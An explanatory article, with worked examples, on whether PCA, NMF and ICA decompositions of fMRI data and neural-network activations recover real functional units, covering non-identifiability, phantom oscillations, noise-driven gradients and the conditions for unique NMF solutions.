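# Do PCA, NMF and ICA Recover Real Units in Neural Activity? The Evidence from fMRI and Artificial Neural Networks

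## What is being decomposed, and what would make a component a real unit?

Principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA) break a large table of numbers into a few patterns that, added together in varying amounts, reproduce the table exactly or approximately. Since the 1990s, brain-imaging researchers have applied methods like these to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. More recently, other researchers have applied the same methods, and newer related ones, to artificial neural networks. Researchers in both fields hope that the patterns correspond to working parts, such as a set of brain regions that handles movement or a direction inside a language model that represents a topic. But each method has to assume something about the patterns in advance,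 and researchers disagree about how much of the result comes from the data and how much from the assumption.

### The two tables

A resting fMRI scan typically lasts four to six minutes and yields an image of the brain every one to three seconds. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* (Lundervold, 2010) describes the usual way to arrange these images in a table, with a row for each time point and a column for each voxel. A five-minute scan with an image every two seconds therefore gives 150 rows, and about 150,000 columns if we use the voxel count for a typical brain from *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, an older popular account.

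A voxel is a box of tissue, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. In that account, it is roughly the size of a grain of rice. It holds thousands of neurons, and the scanner gives one number for all of them. If two groups of neurons with different jobs share a voxel, the measurement combines their activity before any decomposition begins.

That number is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Blood that has given up its oxygen slightly distorts the surrounding magnetic field, which weakens the signal. When neurons become more active they use more oxygen, but within about two seconds the vessels deliver more fresh blood than the neurons need, so the signal rises. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, report that blood flow increases by 30–50%, oxygen consumption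 by only 10–15%, and the signal by less than 1%. The rise peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to die away.

The BOLD signal also tracks neural activity less faithfully than this account suggests. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen consumption alongside BOLD in 40 volunteers who did arithmetic and memory tasks. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. Their estimates come from quantitative MRI rather than radioactive tracers, the standard method, but *Task-evoked deactivations* reports something similar for glucose, whose consumption rose in some regions where BOLD stayed flat or fell. Since fMRI patterns are patterns in blood oxygen, linking them to neurons requires further argument.

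In an artificial network the corresponding quantity is the activation, the number that a neuron outputs for a given input, or the list of such numbers for a whole layer. A researcher feeds in many inputs and records each list as a row, which gives a table of inputs by neurons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The table had 500 million rows, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), and 2,304 columns. Strictly, these columns are dimensions of a vector that the layers pass along, not separate neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. Nothing blurs or delays these numbers, so measurement can't be the reason if a decomposition of them goes wrong.

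### One table, many decompositions

All three methods share the model

X = AS.

X is the table. Each row of S is a pattern with one value per voxel or neuron, which for a scan is a map of the brain. A is the mixing matrix, which gives the weight of each pattern in each row of X. For a scan, each column of A is the time course of one map. The value of voxel j at time i is therefore a weighted sum of the maps' values in voxel j, with the weights taken from row i of A. Real analyses include a noise term or keep fewer patterns than an exact fit would need, so AS only approximates X.

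The analyst knows X and has to work out both A and S, which is one equation with two unknowns. Take any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes. Since QQ⁻¹ changes nothing,

X = AS = A(QQ⁻¹)S = (AQ)(Q⁻¹S).

The new mixing matrix AQ and the new patterns Q⁻¹S fit the data exactly as well as the old ones did.

A scan with two time points and two voxels is enough to see this. Suppose the voxels read (6, 2) at the first time point and (2, 4) at the second. With Q = [1 1; 1 −1], where the semicolon separates the rows, one pair of maps turns into another:

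| | First map | Second map | Time 1: (6, 2) | Time 2: (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and S | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 3 × first + 1 × second | 1 × first + 2 × second |
| AQ and Q⁻¹S | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 × first + 2 × second | 3 × first − 1 × second |

Both rows of the table reproduce the data exactly, but they describe the brain differently. In one, each voxel varies separately. In the other, the two voxels form a network that rises and falls together, and a second component raises one voxel as it lowers the other. Every other invertible Q gives another such pair. A longer scan would not narrow the choice, because each new time point adds a row to A, and Q transforms that row like the rest.

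Analysts often add a penalty on large values to keep the fit stable, but this does not make the answer unique either. *PathFinder* (Zheng, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decomposing several brain-imaging tables jointly, shows that the penalty is unchanged when Q is a rotation. The data can still determine the space that the patterns span, meaning all the maps one can make by adding them up in different amounts. The lack of a unique answer is a problem for someone who wants to name the individual maps. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) points out that it need not worry someone who only wants to reduce the number of dimensions.

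Each method must therefore add an assumption to the data. PCA requires the patterns to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another) and ranks them by how much of the variance each accounts for. NMF allows no negative numbers in the patterns or the weights. ICA looks for patterns that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. An assumption can rule out some decompositions and still leave more than one. For example, non-negativity rules out the see-saw above but allows the pair (6, 2) and (2, 4), with each map switched on at only one time point.

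### Sources, components and units

A source is a pattern that contributed to the data, whether or not any method finds it. A component is a pattern that an algorithm returns. If a separate process drove each voxel in the example, the sources are (2, 0) and (0, 2). An algorithm that returned (1, 1) and (1, −1) would fit the data perfectly, but neither component would match a source. Writers on ICA often use the two words interchangeably. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026), for instance, introduces the sources as the "components" of an unobserved vector, which is mathematically correct but becomes confusing once an algorithm has returned its own components.

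A unit is a source that plays a distinct functional role, and many sources in a brain scan play none. For example, breathing changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, and carbon dioxide widens the vessels. Koc and colleagues describe how the BOLD signal can then shift across the whole brain in a way that looks like the response to a task. A method that isolates the breathing pattern has found a true source but not a unit. Calling a component a unit therefore claims both that the component matches a source and that the source plays a distinct functional role.

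### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence bear on those claims: identifiability, reproducibility, agreement with outside evidence, prediction, and intervention.

Hyvärinen and colleagues define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Their example of a model that fails this test is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ cannot be determined from any number of tosses, and they call it "futile" to interpret the estimates of such a model. Forré notes that one can always reorder the sources, or double one of them and halve its weights. These ambiguities are harmless, so in practice identifiable means unique up to order and scale. *Bounded Simplex-Structured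 Matrix Factorization* (2022) defines the property for a particular data table, so a method can be identifiable on one data set and not on another. Identifiability is established by proof, and the proofs rest on assumptions, for example that the sources are independent. Whether the brain's sources are independent is a separate empirical question.

A component should also reappear when researchers scan new people or restart the algorithm from a different point. Identifiability does not guarantee this, because the theorems assume unlimited data and perfect fitting. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) study sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained dictionaries of patterns that rebuild each activation from a few entries at a time. To prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will converge on the same patterns as one trained on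 all of it, they need identifiability plus three further conditions: both runs optimize the same objective, both samples come to represent the same population, and training gets close to the best solution. Even a reproducible component can be wrong, because a method that applies the same assumption every time can return the same wrong pattern every time. For example, PCA run twice on the two-voxel table gives identical components, whichever pair was real.

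Outside evidence is stronger the less it shares with the original measurement. Koc and colleagues report that the motor and language networks found in people at rest show good spatial agreement with maps from fMRI during tasks such as finger-tapping, and with maps from direct cortical stimulation, in which a surgeon applies a small current to the exposed brain and watches for changes in movement or speech. The agreement with stimulation should count for more, because stimulation mapping does not depend on blood oxygen. Task fMRI also relies on BOLD, so errors in how BOLD reflects neural activity could appear in both the resting and task maps.

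Another test is whether a decomposition can predict data it was not fitted to. Zheng and colleagues took scans of visual cortex from six runs in which volunteers watched moving wedges, rings and bars, and paired each run's scans with its stimulus, making twelve tables. They hid one stimulus, a wedge rotating counter-clockwise, fitted their decomposition to the other eleven tables, and recovered the hidden one. When they left out one hemisphere of the brain, they recovered the stimulus in only half of the visual field, as expected from the anatomy of vision. These results support the set of patterns as a whole, but they don't single out any one pattern. The prediction is a product of weights and patterns, and by their equations a rotation leaves that product unchanged, so every rotated set would have predicted the wedge equally well. For a single component to pass, the prediction has to depend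 on that component and get worse when one from another choice of Q replaces it.

The last test is to change the component and see whether the expected effect follows. *Brain Connectivity Analysis* (Lang, Tomé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional connectivity, a statistical dependence between the activity of different regions, from effective connectivity, the influence of one region on another, and lists perturbing the network as one way to study the second. PCA, NMF and ICA all use statistical dependence alone. In an artificial network, a researcher can delete a pattern from the activations and measure the change in output, but in a human brain the options are mostly stimulation and the study of injuries. The effect also has to be compared with a baseline. On a benchmark that scores whether an edit changes one attribute of a model's answer and leaves the others alone, Korznikov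 and colleagues found that fully trained SAEs scored 0.72, while SAEs with one part held at or near random values scored 0.73.

### Why a good fit passes none of them

Reconstruction measures how close AS comes to X. Because Q leaves AS unchanged, every pair of patterns in the family gets the same score, so even a perfect score doesn't establish identifiability. It also doesn't show that a second run would find the same pair. The score compares the fit with the table it was fitted to, so it provides no outside evidence and tests no new prediction. It also involves no intervention.

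In simulations, a method can reconstruct the data well without recovering the factors that generated it. Zheng and colleagues built tables from factors they had chosen. Their method reconstructed the data well but got the factors wrong, and the true factors appeared only after they ran ICA on the result. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each, combining about 20 of 3,200 known patterns at a time, and trained four designs of SAE on them. When some patterns were much more frequent than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true patterns, nearly all from among the most frequent, and the fourth found 43%. In an easier version with equal frequencies, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of the patterns, while one of the others explained about two thirds of the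 variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the fourth design's stricter limit on how many patterns may be active at once. If they are right, that assumption, rather than the quality of the fit, determined whether the method found the true patterns. These were random patterns in artificial data, and real features may be easier or harder to find.

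Nobody has the true list of units for real activations, but we can check whether two good fits agree. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it from 25 million on. But for one SAE design, only 2% of patterns had a close counterpart in the reference at 5 million tokens, rising to 29% at 50 million. Looser matches could be badly misleading. In one moderately aligned pair from another design, an automatic system labelled the pattern from the small run as words about medicine, particularly cancer, and the reference pattern as mathematical expressions and code snippets.

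## What does PCA find when the real patterns are not orthogonal?

For a given number of patterns, PCA gives the closest possible fit to the table, and because it requires the patterns to be orthogonal, it usually has only one solution. But the sources in a brain or a network need not be orthogonal, and when they aren't, PCA returns mixtures of them.

### Directions of greatest variance

The first step is to subtract each column's mean from X, so that every voxel varies around zero. With n time points, the covariance matrix is then

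C = XᵀX / n,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The entry in row j and column k is the covariance of voxels j and k, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The diagonal holds the variance of each voxel. Now take a map v whose squared values add up to 1. Multiplying an image by v, voxel by voxel, and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the map appears in that image. Over the whole scan these scores have variance vᵀCv, and the first principal component is the map that makes this variance as large as possible. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the second component as the direction, orthogonal to the first, that captures the most remaining variance. Later components continue in the same way.

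The maps that solve this problem are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

Cv = λv.

Each component's eigenvalue λ is the variance of its scores, and analysts list the components from largest eigenvalue to smallest. In X = AS, the eigenvectors are the rows of S and the scores are the columns of A. Scores of different components are always uncorrelated, so PCA constrains the time courses as well as the maps. PCA does not determine a component's sign. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the head, notes that multiplying a component's weights and scores by −1 gives an equivalent component.

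Rebuilding the table from the first k components gives the smallest squared error possible with k patterns. The remaining error is n times the sum of the eigenvalues left out. *Deep data analysis via physically constrained linear unmixing* writes PCA as this least-squares problem, with orthogonality as a constraint. The fit depends only on the space that the patterns span, so the constraint affects the choice of axes within that space but not the error.

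### Two sources 60 degrees apart

Take two voxels and two sources. One source affects only the first voxel, so its map is (1, 0). The other affects both, with the map (0.5, 0.87), which lies 60 degrees away. Their time courses, t₁ and t₂, are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Adding up what each source contributes gives

C = [1.25 0.43; 0.43 0.75].

Multiplying C by the map (0.87, 0.5) gives (1.30, 0.75), which is the same map times 1.5. This map is the first component, and it points at 30 degrees, halfway between the sources. The second component has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and lies at right angles to the first.

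| | Direction | Map | Time course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0° | (1, 0) | t₁ |
| Source 2 | 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | t₂ |
| Component 1 | 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 × (t₁ + t₂) |
| Component 2 | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 × (t₂ − t₁) |

The first component accounts for 75% of the variance, and its time course follows the sum of the two sources. The second component's time course follows their difference. If we interpreted these components as real units, we would infer a shared network and a see-saw, as in the earlier two-voxel table, but neither process took place.

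When two sources have equal variance, the first component lies halfway between them, even when they are nearly orthogonal. For sources 80 degrees apart, it is 40 degrees from each. When the variances differ, the first component lies closer to the stronger source. For example, if the sources are 60 degrees apart and source 1 has four times the variance of source 2, the first component is within 7 degrees of source 1. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 37 degrees from source 2.

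A longer scan would not correct the maps, because PCA uses only the covariance matrix C, and even a precise estimate of C gives the wrong maps. Dyer and Kording illustrate this limitation with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several such clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. Distinguishing the three requires information beyond the covariance, which ICA uses.

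PCA recovers the sources when their maps are orthogonal, their time courses are uncorrelated and their variances differ. In that case, multiplying C by one source's map returns the same map times that source's variance, because the other sources contribute nothing. Orthogonality between maps is hard to satisfy in brain data. Two maps with no negative values are orthogonal only if they have no voxel in common, and two networks can easily share one.

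If two orthogonal sources have equal variances, C stretches every direction in their plane by the same amount. Every direction in that plane is then an eigenvector, and the algorithm's choice among them is arbitrary. Nearly equal variances also make the components unreliable, because the analyst only has an estimate of C. With 150 independent time points, the estimate of a variance of 1 is typically off by about 0.12. Variances of 1 and 1.05 are therefore too close to tell apart, and the components could turn by tens of degrees from one scan to the next. Successive images in a real scan resemble one another, which makes the estimates worse.

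### An early use on brain scans

In *Functional connectivity*, Friston, Frith and colleagues (1993) applied PCA to positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which map brain activity with a radioactive tracer. The volunteers were doing a verbal fluency task, in which people produce words on demand. The researchers concluded that two "independent principal components" accounted for the variance that the experiment had introduced. The first, which was much larger, highlighted what they called an intentional brain system, which earlier studies of verbal fluency had also found. The second involved the anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and Wernicke's area, which is important for understanding language. Its activity changed steadily in one direction over time, and they proposed that this system was related to attention.

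The evidence for the first component is stronger, because it matched the results of earlier studies and PCA could not have produced that match. PCA makes any two components uncorrelated, whatever the data, so the lack of correlation between these two is not a finding. PCA also forced the second component's map to be orthogonal to the first. If the word task and the slow change involved overlapping regions, as seems likely when one of the regions is a language area, PCA would have distorted the weaker pattern most, as it did with source 2 when source 1 was stronger. The attentional interpretation would need support from evidence outside the decomposition.

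### Waves in data that contain none

Many recordings are smooth, meaning that neighbouring time points or voxels have similar values. PCA of such data tends to return waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. According to Dyer and Kording, Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that these wave-shaped components arise from signals that are smooth, or shifted relative to one another, in time or space.

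Eight points on a ring are enough to see why smoothness has this effect. Draw a random number for each point. Then give each point the sum of its own number and its right-hand neighbour's, divided by √2. Every point now has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours, and no covariance with the rest. Many repetitions fill the rows of a table. To find the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, try a wave with the value cos(ωj) at point j. Multiplying the matrix by this wave gives, at point j,

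cos(ωj) + 0.5 cos(ω(j − 1)) + 0.5 cos(ω(j + 1)) = (1 + cos ω) cos(ωj).

Multiplying the wave by the covariance matrix only rescales it, so the wave is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 + cos ω. Only whole numbers of cycles fit the ring. The eigenvalue is 2 for a flat pattern, 1.71 for one cycle, 1 for two, 0.29 for three, and 0 for a pattern that alternates from point to point. PCA therefore lists the slowest waves first, even though the data are only random numbers added in pairs. The sine and cosine waves of a given frequency have equal eigenvalues, so even the position of the peaks is arbitrary.

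The same calculation works whenever the covariance of two points on a ring depends only on the distance between them. Unlike a ring, a real recording has ends, which alter the waves somewhat. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems on a regular grid, with the same statistics at every point. The components correspond to the waves that fit the grid, and each eigenvalue corresponds to the strength of its wave in the data.

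Shifts produce waves by another route. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) considers neurons that all carry one bell-shaped signal z(t), with neuron i responding at strength aᵢ and shifted in time by τᵢ. For small shifts,

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the rate of change of z. Without the shifts there is one pattern, and with them there are two. The extra one rises and then dips, like a single cycle of an oscillation. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components of the animals' decision signal closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the paper judges them likely artefacts. Response times in such experiments inevitably vary by tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the shifts are always there.

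Larger shifts give the full set of waves. In a demonstration on his blog, Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random numbers, repeated each five times to make a jagged series of 250 values, and then made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. PCA of the copies gave sine and cosine waves, even though the original series had no rhythm and the copies differed only in where the series started.

A random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step, has wave-shaped components too. Over a finite stretch of time, the slowest component is half a cycle, so it only rises or only falls. The second PET component also changed in only one direction, so slow random drift could have produced that time course without any attentional system. Plotting two such components against each other gives smooth loops (Lissajous curves) that look like a meaningful path. *Dynamics of Transient Structure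 in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which uses PCA to follow artificial networks through training, warns that turning points on these paths need not mean anything. The researchers interpreted the turning points in their own plots only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar data showed the same trend.

### Checking for phantom waves

Repeating the scan does not expose the problem. A second scan is as smooth as the first, so it gives the same waves, and they reconstruct the new data well because slow waves reconstruct any smooth data well. One warning sign is that each component has a single frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance, which *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of what a network learned about atomic nuclei, describes as the typical pattern for phantom oscillations. In that study, the leading components of the network's internal vectors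 for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd. Alternation from one number to the next is the fastest possible wave, and in smooth data it would explain the least variance, so these components are probably not phantom oscillations.

A more direct check is to run the same analysis on artificial data that are as smooth as the real data but have no rhythm. Climate researchers do a version of this for singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which applies PCA to delayed copies of a single time series. *Monte Carlo SSA* compares the components of temperature records with those of "coloured" noise, whose neighbouring values are correlated. In two historical records, the evidence for cycles lasting years or decades was considerably weaker than earlier analyses had suggested. White noise, which has no correlation between neighbours, would be too weak a test, because smooth data can differ from it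 without containing any cycle.

### Gradients from random numbers

A slow spatial wave across a brain region looks like a gradient, a gradual change in what the tissue responds to. Real gradients exist in the primary visual cortex, for example, where neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Elsewhere, researchers often infer gradients from fMRI by connectopic mapping, which compares voxels by how their activity correlates with the rest of the brain. One common version links the most similar voxels into a graph and takes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from that graph. This method is related to PCA but uses a different matrix.

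Watson and Andrews (2023), in *Connectopic mapping techniques do not reflect functional gradients in the brain*, tested whether processing alone could create the gradients that connectopic mapping finds. They took about two hours of fMRI from each of 15 people watching *Forrest Gump* and made a second version in which white noise of the same mean and variance replaced the signal in every voxel. They then processed both versions in the standard way, blurring them over 6 mm (twice the width of a voxel) and resampling them onto a standard brain or the cortical surface. The noise gave no gradient without these steps, but either one was enough to produce gradients. In the visual cortex, hippocampus and striatum, these closely resembled the gradients from the real scans, as they did in 100 patches covering the whole cortex.

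Hippocampal gradients from noise were highly consistent across volunteers, so agreement between people does not show that a gradient reflects brain function. After blurring, the main gradient from a person's real scan matched the one from that person's noise about as well as real gradients matched across people. In the visual cortex, where the map of the visual field is known, real data predicted that map better than noise did. But the real data were also smoother, so Watson and Andrews could not say how much of the advantage came from brain function. When they widened the region to include two neighbouring visual areas, the method missed the reversals in the map that mark the borders between areas.

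The best-known large-scale gradient in the brain runs from regions that handle a single sense or movement to regions that combine many kinds of information. Watson and Andrews analysed the whole brain with a second version of the method, which compares every location with every other, and found this gradient in the real data but not in noise. Smoothness alone therefore does not explain it. However, the gradient depended on the choice of similarity measure. With one alternative, it mainly separated the primary visual cortex from everything else. Watson and Andrews think gradients probably reflect brain function in part, citing studies in which gradients vary with task, age and behaviour.

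Later work has kept using gradients, sometimes with a correction for smoothness. *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe* treats the large-scale gradients as principles of brain organisation and places the connections of the temporal lobe along them. *Shared functional organization between pulvinar-cortical and cortico-cortical connectivity* compares maps of the connections of the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain, with gradients across the cortex. It tests the correlations against artificial maps of equal smoothness, to guard against two maps matching merely because both are smooth. It does not test whether smooth noise would have produced the gradient itself, which was Watson and Andrews's objection.

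### PCA before other methods

PCA is still useful for shrinking a table. With 150,000 voxels, the full covariance matrix has 22.5 billion entries, but after subtracting the means, 150 images can vary in at most 149 directions. Watson and Andrews used PCA this way before building their graph. They kept every component, one fewer than the number of time points, so this step rotated the data without losing any information. ICA also usually starts with PCA and uses its eigenvalues to scale the data for whitening.

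Most analysts discard some components, which can remove sources. In the 60-degree example, keeping both components preserves all the data, so a later method could still recover the two sources. Keeping only the first component preserves 75% of the variance but leaves only the sum of the two time courses, which no later method can separate.

Small sources are especially at risk of being discarded with the low-variance components. Suppose all 150,000 voxels have equal variance and one source drives 100 of them. That source can account for at most 0.07% of the total variance. A rule that keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance can discard up to 5%, which is 75 times the source's maximum share, so the source may be lost. *A dynamic generative model can extract interpretable oscillatory components* presents a method for recordings from many sensors that searches for oscillations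 only in the leading principal components and uses the others to estimate the noise. It would treat a weak source in those other components as noise.

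## When does NMF find the true parts?

Unlike PCA, NMF allows two maps without negative values to share a region. Its only constraint is that the patterns and the weights contain no negative numbers. Papers on the method usually write W for the mixing matrix A and H for the patterns S:

X ≈ WH, with W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0.

Many papers put the images in columns rather than rows, which swaps W and H. The analyst chooses the number of patterns.

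### Fitting by multiplication

Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a simple way to reduce the squared error. It starts from positive numbers and alternates between two updates:

H_aj ← H_aj × (WᵀX)_aj / (WᵀWH)_aj

W_ia ← W_ia × (XHᵀ)_ia / (WHHᵀ)_ia

Here H_aj is the value of pattern a in voxel j, and W_ia is the pattern's weight in image i. Suppose there is only one pattern, with weight 1 in the first image and 2 in the second, and its current value in some voxel is 1. The measured values for that voxel are 3 in the first image and 6 in the second. The numerator is 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. The denominator uses the current reconstruction, 1 and 2, in place of the data, so it is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Multiplying by 15/5 raises the pattern's value in the voxel to 3, which reproduces both measurements.

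With several patterns, the updates take many rounds. Each update multiplies every number by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so none can turn negative. Lee and Seung also proved that the error never rises.

The ban on negative numbers tends to favour parts because one pattern cannot cancel another. PCA can rebuild a face by adding one face-like pattern and subtracting another. In NMF, a pattern that includes a moustache is of little use for clean-shaven faces, since no other pattern can remove the moustache. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) adds that a few patterns have to be combined to rebuild many images, which favours small features that many images share.

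### Parts of faces and whole faces

In 1999, Lee and Seung applied NMF to 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, and asked for 49 patterns. The patterns looked like noses, eyes and mouths, which made the method popular. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* repeated the experiment on the same photographs and also found parts. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found parts in 13,232 larger photographs.

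Hoyer got whole-face patterns from a different collection of faces, called ORL, which confirmed an earlier group's finding. That group attributed this mainly to poor alignment. If the faces are not lined up, a nose falls on different pixels in different photographs, so no single pattern can represent it. *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2014) describes whole-face patterns as a well-known outcome of NMF on ORL.

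Hoyer then added a setting for sparsity. For a pattern x with n pixels, he defined

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1),

which is 1 if a single pixel is non-zero and 0 if all pixels are equal. On ORL, raising the sparseness of the patterns from 0.5 to 0.75 turned whole faces into parts. On the original photographs, lowering it to 0.2 did the reverse. Requiring a sparseness of 0.8 in the weights, with the patterns left free, also gave whole faces there. All of these solutions were non-negative, so non-negativity did not by itself decide between parts and wholes. *Sparse NMF with Archetypal Regularization* (2021) even obtained both in one run: some patterns were complete faces and others were foreheads, cheeks or eyes.

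### Edges around a cone

NMF can give different answers for the same data. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per voxel. Because the weights are non-negative, every image lies inside the cone whose edges are the patterns. The patterns are also non-negative, so the cone can't extend past the axes. Many cones may meet both conditions, and each gives a different set of patterns.

Take two voxels, and suppose that the second voxel's reading divided by the first's always lies between 1/2 and 2. Three of the pairs of patterns that fit are:

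| First pattern | Second pattern | How they make the image (6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 6 × first + 9 × second |
| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 1 × first + 2 × second |
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 × first + 4 × second |

Any first pattern with a ratio from 0 to 1/2 fits the data when paired with any second pattern whose ratio is 2 or more. In the top row each pattern involves only one voxel, so the two voxels are unrelated, while in the bottom row both patterns involve both voxels. More images with ratios in the same range would not narrow the choice. But if the scan also included one image with only the first voxel active and one with only the second, the ratios would range from zero to infinity, and only the top row would fit.

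*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) extended this argument to any number of voxels. If there are as many patterns as voxels and every reading is above zero, one can always tilt the edges slightly inwards and still enclose the data, so the answer is never unique.

With three or more voxels, however, the data don't have to reach the axes. Three axes are like the lines where the floor and two walls of a room meet in a corner. On each of these surfaces, one voxel's value is zero. An ice-cream cone pushed into the corner touches all three surfaces but not the lines between them. Donoho and Stodden proved that the corner is the only three-edged cone that encloses the ice-cream cone and stays inside the room. NMF therefore has a unique answer for data that spread out this far, even if no image shows activity in only one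 voxel.

### Each part without the others

Donoho and Stodden then asked which collections of images spread out far enough. They studied images of figures whose parts can each take several positions, such as a stick figure with movable limbs. They proved that NMF has a unique and correct answer under three conditions. Every image must be a sum of the parts with non-negative weights. Each part, in each position, must include at least one pixel where no other part or position appears. And the collection must contain every combination of positions.

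The last condition separates the parts. No limb appears alone in an image, but each limb position is missing from some images, and across those images the other limbs go through all their positions. A pattern that combined a raised left arm with a bent right leg couldn't be used to build an image with the arm raised and the leg straight, because NMF can't subtract the bent leg.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) states a weaker condition that all data must meet for the answer to be unique. For any two parts, some images must contain the first without the second, and others the second without the first. If a volunteer presses a button only when a picture appears, for example, the motor network is active only when the visual network is. An algorithm could then add a little of the visual map to the motor map and reduce the visual network's weights to compensate,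 without changing the fit. The motor component would then include some visual cortex. The maps must meet the same condition, so neither may lie entirely inside the other.

To test their theorem, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, and ran Lee and Seung's code on them. The code recovered all 16 limb positions. But the figure's torso appeared in every image, which violated the theorem's conditions, and traces of it contaminated several limb patterns. Because every image shows exactly one position of the left arm, attaching the torso to all four left-arm patterns fits the images just as well as keeping it separate. Anything always active in a brain scan would cause the same problem.

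Later proofs relaxed these conditions, but both W and H still need some zeros. Fu and colleagues tested this requirement on artificial, noise-free data with 3 to 15 patterns. When about a third of the entries in each factor were zero, NMF recovered the true factors accurately. When one factor had no zeros, the errors were 80 to 600 times as large. Researchers can't check this requirement directly in real data, because the true weights and patterns are unknown.

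### Starting points and the number of patterns

Even when the answer is unique, an algorithm may not reach it. Finding the best H for a fixed W is straightforward, and so is finding the best W for a fixed H. But Lee and Seung point out that solving for both together can have local minima, solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Different starting values can therefore give different patterns. Analysts can run NMF many times and keep the run with the lowest error. This guards against poor local minima, but it doesn't help analysts choose between the three pairs in the table, which all have an error of zero.

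The number of patterns also matters more in NMF than in PCA, where adding a component leaves the earlier ones unchanged. For example, if the data are two images, (2, 1) and (1, 2), the best single pattern is (1, 1) or any positive multiple of it. If we fit two patterns, neither can be (1, 1), because no second non-negative pattern could combine with it to make both images. A pattern that looks like a shared network can therefore disappear when the analyst fits one more.

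Asking for too many patterns causes a different problem. *Non-negative sparse coding* tested NMF on 3 by 3 pixel images built from known features made of bars. NMF reached essentially zero error with six patterns, so using ten could not improve the fit, and there was no basis for preferring one set of ten over another. Adding a penalty for dense weights favored sets that included two-bar patterns, because one such pattern could replace two single bars.

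### Signals below the baseline

The raw output of an MRI scanner is positive, so NMF can run on it. But a task changes the BOLD signal by less than 1%. If two voxels have the same baseline and each varies by 1% in either direction, their ratio stays between 0.98 and 1.02. The data then lie in a far narrower cone than in the example, so even more sets of patterns can fit them.

Analysts usually remove the baseline, either by subtracting each voxel's mean or by measuring the change from rest. Subtracting the mean makes some values negative whatever the brain does, but a fall below the resting level, called a negative BOLD response, may carry information about the brain.

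*Negative BOLD responses during hand and foot movements* lists three possible causes of these responses. When one hand moves, the motor cortex that controls it may inhibit its counterpart on the other side of the brain. A task that uses one sense may reduce activity in areas that serve another, as when activity in the visual cortex drops while people feel an object. Or an active region may draw blood away from a neighbouring region supplied by the same artery ("blood steal"), even if the neurons in the neighbouring region have not changed their activity.

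Blood steal can't explain every fall in the BOLD signal. In *Sustained Negative BOLD Response in Human fMRI Finger Tapping Task*, many of the falls were too far from any active region to share its artery, and some were in the opposite hemisphere. *FMRI and intra-cranial electrocorticography recordings in the same human subjects* compared scans with electrode recordings from the same people and linked negative BOLD to silenced neurons. The rises and falls came from the same location, so blood moving to a neighbouring region is unlikely to explain them.

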